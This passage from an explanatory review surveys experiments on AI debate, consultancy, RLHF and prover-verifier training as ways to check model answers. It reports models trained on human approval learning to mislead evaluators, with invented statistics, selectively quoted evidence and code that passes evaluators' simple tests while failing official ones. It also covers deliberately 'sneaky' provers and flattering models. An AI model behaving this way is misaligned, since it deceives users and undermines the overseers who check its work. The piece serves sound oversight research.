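The physicians who used CORA saw the passages it cited for its own answer but not those that favoured another answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in what experimenters call consultancy, where one adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For debate to work, it must be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

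### How the experiments work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The judge sees a difficult question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, only one of which is right. The advisers have read the story but the judge has not, and she is unlikely to know the answer from elsewhere because the story is fiction. In a debate, two advisers each defend one answer. In a consultancy, a single adviser defends an answer assigned at random, which is right about half the time, and the judge does not know when. Advisers may quote short passages, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine. A consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge can read equally long arguments in both set-ups.

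The judge starts by stating how likely she thinks each answer is. After every round she revises these probabilities, and she may ask questions, explain her doubts or demand evidence. She also decides when to stop. Her verdict is correct if she ends up favouring the right answer. Judges also competed on a score that rewards honest probabilities:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigns to the right answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, assigning 90% to the right answer scores −0.15, and assigning it 10% scores −3.3.

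Most of the advisers were members of a university debating team. Judges were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. But their average score in consultancies was −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of that. They would have scored slightly better by always saying 50%, because they were often very confident when they were wrong.

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges accepted GPT-4's answer in 74% of the consultancies where it was right, so they were nearly 6 times as likely to accept a right answer from it as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). Judges were right about as often in GPT-4's consultancies (80%) as in its debates (78%).

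Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but used more persuasive AI advisers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. These are the judges' accuracies:

| | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
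| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive made AI judges less accurate, because it helped the consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The judges' accuracy improved when debaters were made more persuasive.

In these experiments, debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge more of the relevant passages from a text it could not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the advisers could see a text that the judge could not, debate usually helped, though judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and other questions with no hidden text, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues also point out that in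 Khan and colleagues' data, verdicts were more accurate when judges saw only the verified quotations than when they saw the arguments as well.

### Claims about COVID-19 and new technologies

Later experiments used factual claims from everyday life. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite. In 448 consultancies, where participants heard one side, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In 448 debates, where they heard both, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven percentage points.

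The small change in accuracy after consultancy conceals a large change in people's willingness to agree. The published results make it possible to calculate how often participants shared the consultant's view before and after hearing it:

| | Agreed with the consultant when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing it | 61.9% | 39.1% | 1.58 |
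| After hearing it | 83.9% | 62.6% | 1.34 |

Agreement rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 23.5 points when it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, d′ barely changed (0.58 before, 0.67 after), while the acceptance threshold fell from about zero to −0.66. Cai and colleagues' AI judges showed the same pattern when they read plausible explanations.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and subjects few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic airliners. Its 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement, heard one or both sides, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research into them. Accuracy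 fell from 51.25% to 48.75% when participants heard one side (consultancy) and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they heard both (debate).

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group initially scored 41% when choosing between two answers on an unfamiliar subject. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the group was probably unlucky and would tend to do better the second time whatever it read in between. Two other groups also read debates, before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. A gain of around ten points is therefore a better estimate. The consultancy and debate groups were also small (the percentages imply 80 and 92 people), so the nine-point difference between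 their final accuracies could be due to chance.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) and possibly after debate too (85.3% to 78.9%). Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate (84.8% to 90.4%) but made Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, much less accurate (72.3% to 47.5%). These models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to gain from an adviser than the human participants did.

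### When the adviser chooses its own side

In all these consultancies, the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time. A good model is right much more often than that on most questions, and when it is wrong, it is usually defending an answer it chose itself. A poor result for consultancy might therefore be weak evidence about asking an ordinary model for its reasons.

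This objection is correct about accuracy. If Rahman and colleagues' consultant had been right nine times in ten, and participants had responded to its arguments for right and wrong answers exactly as they did, their accuracy would have risen from 62% to 79%, still below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer. But the likelihood ratio does not depend on how often the consultant is right. It would still be 1.34, so a participant's agreement would raise the chance that the answer was right only from 90% to 92%.

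The ratio itself could change if a model's own mistakes are easier or harder to notice than wrong answers it is told to defend. Its own mistakes might be harder to notice, because a model may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' experiment. A model's own mistakes also tend to fall on difficult questions, where the judge is likely to go wrong too.

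Researchers can test this with open consultancy, in which the adviser picks an answer and then argues for it. Kenton and colleagues did so by selecting the consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was defending the answer it would have chosen. Gemini's choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. Kenton and colleagues report that the AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance would be about 1. When an opponent argued against Gemini's choice, judges caught many more of its mistakes but accepted fewer of its right answers. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone, because it was usually right.

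*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mainly compared debate with open consultancy. In open consultancy, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. In debate, the strong model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

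In three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. It made no difference in the other two pairs. In the three successful pairs, the judge's rate of false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic therefore made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

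Debate therefore still has an advantage over a fairer form of consultancy, but only for some judges.

### Why an opposing argument helps, and when it does not

An opponent can help by pointing to a flaw that the judge can confirm but would not have found. If a reader asked for more reasons from the model that called 221 prime, she might get only more true statements about the number. An opponent who replies that 221 is 13 × 17 settles the question, because anyone can check the multiplication. In a long argument, a good opponent points directly to a single flaw that spot-checking would often miss.

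An opponent also has a reason to mention what the consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The judge could ask for anything, but had not read the story and did not know what to ask for.

In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the critic might name an input on which the program failed or show that the proposed rule did not fit the puzzle. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually tested what the critic wrote. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had checked the solution itself in 82% of those that followed consultancies but only 31% of those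 that followed debates. With a critic present, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions or to establish a general rule.

A correct objection does not help a judge who cannot settle the disputed point. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest AI judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

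The wrong side can also argue better. In 46% of the human debates that misled Michael and colleagues' judges, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from that debater, and in 29%, the other side had appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge's. (Some debates had more than one of these problems.)

Longer exchanges seem to add little. Elasky and colleagues' judges did as well after the critic's first statement as after a full debate, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Kenton and colleagues also report that Khan and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when judges, human or AI, could ask questions during a debate. Questioning a model further may still expose a mistake, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it will make the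 user's verdict more reliable.

### What the judge already believes

People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already think, a habit that psychologists call confirmation bias. It affects the check because most people have at least a guess before they ask a model for advice. Rahman and colleagues' results show how participants responded to the consultant depending on their first answer:

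| Participant's first answer | Agreed at the end when the consultant was right | Agreed at the end when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 89.6% | 81.1% | 1.1 |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 74.7% | 50.7% | 1.5 |

When the consultant defended what participants already believed, its reasons did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave up only 19% of the wrong answers it supported. When it disagreed with them, they were more discerning, but half of those who had started with the right answer still gave it up.

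In 133 consultancies, participants abandoned their first answer for the consultant's, and in 71 of these their first answer had been right. If the consultant were right nine times in ten and the rates of persuasion stayed the same, 89% of such changes would lead to the right answer. People who have been talked out of an opinion should therefore care a good deal about how often the adviser is right on this kind of question, which they can't learn from the argument itself.

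Wrong consultants talked 60% of the mainstream participants out of a right answer, but only 39% of the sceptical ones. People who distrust official accounts of COVID-19 may also be slower to trust an AI that cites scientific papers, although Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation. Mainstream participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

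Confidence in a correct answer can protect people from a false argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answers. False arguments were relatively less successful when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also probably consult AI mostly when they are unsure, and true arguments had no advantage over false ones in those cases.

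People can also get their beliefs from the adviser. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

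GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 73% with the list and 74% without it, so their research made them no more accurate than if they had accepted its answers. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have looked for evidence supporting an answer they had already read, although the questions were also hard for people outside these fields to research.

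### Asking a model for the case against its own advice

A user with only one model can ask it to argue against its own recommendation. Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested something similar. They gave 192 people four questions each from similar subjects and let them question a model freely. The model's first answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers.

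Those who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. Neither group outperformed the model. Reading both arguments made people less likely to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong. They were also less confident when the model was right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

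Across both groups, participants ended up agreeing with roughly 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, almost the same as for Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, although here nobody had told the model which answer to favor. In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation.

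How the user asks probably matters. If she tells the model to argue against its advice, it will produce objections whether or not the advice is right, so their presence isn't evidence of a mistake. She has to judge the objections, which can lack substance, like the possible errors listed in the exam study's two-sided explanation of a correct integral.

Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was informative. It took its position after seeing the solution but before reading the argument for it. The models in these experiments were better at checking solutions than at finding them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but correctly judged whether a solution was right 76% to 91% of the time. When they erred as critics, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing faults.

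A user can imitate this by pasting the advice, without the reasons, into a new conversation and asking whether it is right and, if not, exactly what is wrong. An objection she can confirm should count for more than the model's approval. The approval may only repeat the original mistake, because models often give the same wrong answer in separate conversations, as Akimitsu found with economics problems.

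Elasky and colleagues used only problems whose solutions a computer could check, and they leave open whether a critic would help with less clear-cut questions. If a critic told the bakery owner that rents near the second shop had risen by a fifth in two years, she could look that up. She would still have to decide whether the risk of a higher rent next year outweighed the risk that she might struggle to pay rent on both shops over the winter.

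## How training changes the justifications models give

In most of the debates and consultancies, advisers defended wrong answers because researchers had told them to. Nobody gives an ordinary model that instruction, but training can have a similar effect if it rewards whatever convinces people. Premise 3 rules this out, but the premise is rarely strictly true of chat models, because developers use RLHF to train them to write answers that people rate highly. How much this matters depends on how closely people's ratings match the correctness of the answers.

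RLHF usually starts with people comparing or grading a model's answers. Developers then train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts those ratings, because asking people about every answer would take too long. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure doesn't measure correctness directly, so right answers score higher than wrong ones only if the ratings reflect the difference.

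### Choosing the most convincing answer

In a much simpler version of this training, a model writes several answers to the same question and a rater keeps the most convincing one. Suppose each answer has an even chance of being right, and 200 typical answers divide up like this:

| Justification | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvincing | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Convincing | 65 | 30 | 68% |
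| Very convincing | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Convincing answers are right about twice as often as unconvincing ones, so the rater's judgement is worth something. But most of the few very convincing answers are wrong, perhaps because invented evidence can fit a conclusion better than real evidence does. If the candidates are independent of each other and the rater breaks ties at random, the answers she keeps look like this:

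| Candidates per question | At least convincing | Very convincing | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 27% | 58% |
| 16 | 100% | 71% | 43% |
| 64 | 100% | 99% | 34% |

Choosing from four candidate answers raises the share of convincing answers by 41 percentage points but the share of right answers by only 8. With 16 candidates, the chosen answers are even more convincing, but they are right less often than answers picked at random. As the number of candidates grows, the share of right answers approaches 33%, because only 33% of very convincing answers are right. Further selection would have kept helping if most of them had been right.

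Selection also weakens the reader's check. Suppose a reader with the same tastes as the rater accepts any answer she finds at least convincing. With one candidate per question, she accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. With four candidates, she accepts 98% of right answers and 94% of wrong ones, so the ratio falls to 1.04. The answers she receives are better on average, but her approval is now almost no evidence that an answer is right, because the rater has already removed nearly everything she would have rejected.

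### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this problem directly with human evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to solve programming problems. For each passage, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

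Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages. One was specific to the task and was trained on human judges' verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate research. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. For the programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

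The evaluators then judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. A verdict of "unsure" counted as a rejection.

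| | Incorrect verdicts before RLHF | Incorrect verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the models were right barely more often. Greater willingness to accept answers cannot explain all of this. About half of the original model's answers about the passages were right, so evaluators who simply accepted more of everything would have made more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on right ones. With the task-specific reward, they instead did worse than chance. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after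 RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, it began by defending answer A and ended up supporting answer B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or quoted selectively was more convincing. One evaluator said they agreed with an argument because of its economic statistics, which the model had made up.

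RLHF changed the programs in a similar way. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests. RLHF had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, the same kind people tended to use.

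Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and the evaluators' false acceptances rose much less than with the other rewards. The models' arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, because training didn't reward the models for improving them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. These results suggest that the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

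### Missing information in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found serious faults. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to compare the full and shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model usually could not find the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could not check whether an answer was correct.

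Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after correcting these faults. They used a newer language model that could take in the whole passage, had it reason before answering, and gave the passage to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings. They also did not repeat the human study, so they cannot say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

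The programming experiment had milder faults. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited how long a solution could be, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model from that experiment.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often cannot check everything either. The setup is unrealistic for training a model to answer questions about a text, since a developer could easily supply the text, but it is more realistic for training a model to give qualitative advice. Raters comparing two replies to the bakery owner would know no more than she does about how a second shop would turn out, and there is no missing passage to give them. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but reasonable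 evidence about what it does when the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues write that training on approval has already led models in commercial products to mislead people, and that this approval came from users rather than paid annotators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models more agreeable but less truthful. It also mentions a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

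### Error verifiability during training

Zhu and colleagues measured how training affects error verifiability, using models whose developers had published versions from several stages. Their balanced score compares a reader's verdict on an answer shown alone with the verdict on the same answer shown with its justification. The first verdict and the truth together sort the answers into four groups:

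- right answers that the reader accepted without the justification
- right answers that she rejected without it
- wrong answers that she rejected without it
- wrong answers that she accepted without it

Let v₁ to v₄ be the share of correct verdicts in each group once the reader has seen the justification. The score is then

v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A perfect reader scores 1. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, because she is always right about the first two groups and always wrong about the others. A reader who ignores the justification and repeats her first verdict also scores 0.5. To score well, a reader has to keep her correct verdicts and change her wrong ones.

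Three small commercial models acted as the readers. They could reason briefly when they saw an answer alone but had to respond immediately when they saw the justification, because these settings produced the verdicts closest to human ones in a separate study. The figures below average the results of two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of general academic questions. The last two columns average the two groups of wrong answers and the two groups of right answers, respectively.

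| Stage of training | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training on text | 26% | 0.63 | 72% | 55% |
| After training on example answers | 44% | 0.71 | 73% | 69% |
| After preference optimisation | 53% | 0.73 | 69% | 76% |
| Final version | 54% | 0.73 | 71% | 76% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the balanced score changes little while accuracy improves greatly. Their figures show that the score rose noticeably at first, when the models learned from example answers, and very little after that. The AI readers rejected wrong answers about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, so none of the score's overall gain came from wrong answers.

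The third stage, preference optimisation, is the closest to RLHF and trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. After this stage, the AI readers accepted 7 percentage points more of the right answers and rejected 4 points fewer of the wrong ones. If these averages count as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 and the criterion fell from +0.05 to −0.10. The readers had become more willing to accept answers but hardly better at judging them, much as Cai and colleagues' judges did when they saw plausible explanations. The share of wrong answers caught fell most for Tulu's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Before preference optimisation, seeing a justification led the readers to reject 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, compared with 60% afterwards.

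Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation makes every response more fluent and so removes signs of error. Another possible reason is that a more accurate model makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where they are harder to spot. Sorting the answers by the reader's first verdict controls for some of this difficulty, but probably not all.

The same problem affects their comparison of seven finished models, in which the more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores. On the mathematics problems, the strongest models made too few mistakes to show much. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of one set of 200 right, which leaves about three wrong answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, gives better evidence:

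| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers first accepted, then rejected | Wrong answers rejected both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 56% | 0.65 | 48% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 0.64 | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.54 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.56 | 5% | 28% |

Qwen3 and Grok-4 were about equally accurate, but the readers caught far fewer of Grok-4's mistakes than Qwen3's. The difference therefore can't be due only to the number of mistakes, although the two models may have failed on different questions. All these models are now at least a generation old, and stronger readers would presumably catch more mistakes.

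A more accurate model can leave readers with almost as many undetected mistakes as a less accurate one. If the two groups of wrong answers are equally common, readers would miss about 15 mistakes in every 100 answers from OLMo 2 and 14 in every 100 from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 makes far fewer mistakes, but readers miss nearly all of them. Although they still get many more right answers from DeepSeek-V3, they lose most of the benefit of checking its justifications for signs of error.

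Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 university students who had passed a short test of mathematics and English. Without scratch paper or a calculator, each student judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems with the model's justification and eight without it. They were correct 80.9% of the time with a justification and 83.6% without one, a difference that could easily be chance with about 150 verdicts of each kind. The study makes a large benefit unlikely for students like these, who could mostly judge the answers unaided. The AI readers, when they had to answer without reasoning first, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with a justification, so justifications may help mainly when they supply reasoning that the reader could not do.

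### Adding outside information

Changing how a justification was written did little to help the AI readers. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a formal style or more concisely, but none of these changes reliably raised the balanced score. They also found that adding expressions of doubt to only the model's least confident answers worked no better than adding them to every answer, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

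Two methods did help, and both added information from outside the original response. In the first, a model compared the response with other responses to the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to point out the doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score on mathematics problems by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. It did not reliably help on factual questions, probably because comparing responses can show that they disagree about a fact but not which one is right.

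For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification. The rewritten version kept the original answer but included a note wherever a claim was false or impossible to verify. The balanced score rose by 0.03 to 0.09. A user with access to the stronger model could just ask it the question, so the result is more useful as evidence than as a remedy. It shows that the original justifications lacked the information needed to find their mistakes, and that rewording them could not add it.

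### How many convincing answers are right

A more general argument against selecting for approval arose in an online discussion of AI researcher Jan Leike's proposal to build a "minimal viable product", an AI system just capable enough to take over research on making AI do what people want. People would then only have to recognise good solutions, which he expected to be easier than finding them. Critics replied that far more documents look like good solutions than are good solutions, so a proposal that training selects only for looking good will almost certainly be bad.

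One participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A text picked at random from the promising ones has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being correct. If an excellent researcher spent five years reviewing each text, perhaps only 2¹⁵⁰ would look promising, but the chance would still be about one in 10¹⁵. To find a correct text, the search would need some way to favour truth, which further selection for appearance cannot provide.

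Christiano replied that the argument applies just as well to people. Almost every document that a person could write to look like good research would also be bad, but people do produce good research, and others recognise it. The argument also implies that a reviewer's skill makes almost no difference until the reviewer is almost perfect, which he thought was obviously wrong. In his view, deceiving a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier than deception if the review is long and includes well-informed critics.

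The critics answered that people who write proposals make honest mistakes, but nobody has selected their proposals for looking right while being wrong. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's argument relies partly on the colleague's motives. An author also knows how she reached her conclusion and can judge whether the method was sound, but the reviewer of an AI's proposal may have only the text. Leike himself doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal and hoped that AI assistance would help them find flaws.

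Training starts with a language model that has learned from human writing, much of it by people trying to be right, and changes it gradually. The numbers in the counting argument instead describe a random draw from all convincing texts, and no training procedure works like that. Whether the model becomes more accurate or more misleading depends on which change more easily raises its reward. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, and the language model became more accurate. Without the passage, a false argument could get as high a reward as a true one. The counting argument is therefore most worrying where the evaluator can't tell good work from bad, which supports Christiano's point that the evaluator's skill matters. For the same reason, his reply gives little reassurance to someone who has a few minutes to judge a subject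 she doesn't know.

### Training justifications that are easier to check

If training can teach a model to get wrong answers past a reader, it might also teach the reader to spot them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large prover model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier model scored how likely each solution was to be right. The verifier stood in for a human reader who is less capable than the system she is checking.

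In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds. The prover then practised two roles. It earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated convincing, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. Those incorrect solutions became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

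Human contractors then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors seemed to catch fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

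The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

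Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding only one quality. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which resembles ordinary RLHF, it could eventually exploit the verifier's mistakes so well that fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Provers generally took longer to exploit verifiers from later rounds. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. A developer who avoids training on human approval can therefore still get justifications that people cannot use.

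The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, which is a problem for premise 4, that right advice comes with a justification the reader will accept. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". If the figures held for other questions, a developer who required solutions the verifier could check would give up 20 right answers per 100 questions. A reader who could not check anything would do better with the less legible model, as long as she knew how accurate it was.

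Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was higher than necessary because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. As before, a sneaky version wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. On 1,024 grade-school problems, these were the results:

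| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers as rewritten by the translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the comparison may exaggerate its advantage over ordinary prover-verifier training, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution. They describe the rewritten solutions as shorter and better organised, but did not test them on people, so it is unknown whether human readers would find them easier to judge.

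The method deliberately produces post-hoc explanations, in which the translator must defend the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. The reader's only protection is a verifier that has learned to reject bad solutions. For the same protection, a person reading the text would have to be as hard to fool as that verifier.

Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter approach by Amit and colleagues, called self-proving models. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written procedure that queries the model about every answer, even after training. It must reject wrong answers from any model, including one trying to deceive it. A learned verifier offers no such guarantee, because researchers can only test it against the attacks they think of. But people can write a fixed procedure only if they can define a right answer exactly.

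Prover-verifier training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody knows which of the prover's solutions the verifier should reject. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be legible on many such problems might remain legible on others, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this. Developers could not train a helpful and a sneaky adviser on the bakery owner's question, since they do not know which recommendation is wrong, but they could still ask people which reply they prefer.

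## Forecasters' reasons compared with what happened

Forecasts are closer to the bakery owner's question than exam problems are, and researchers can score them. Someone predicting whether a government will fall before June has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence and can't look up or prove the answer, but it will be known in June. Forecasting doesn't involve judging which outcome would be better, as qualitative advice does, but it is still the best available test of informal reasoning.

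The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

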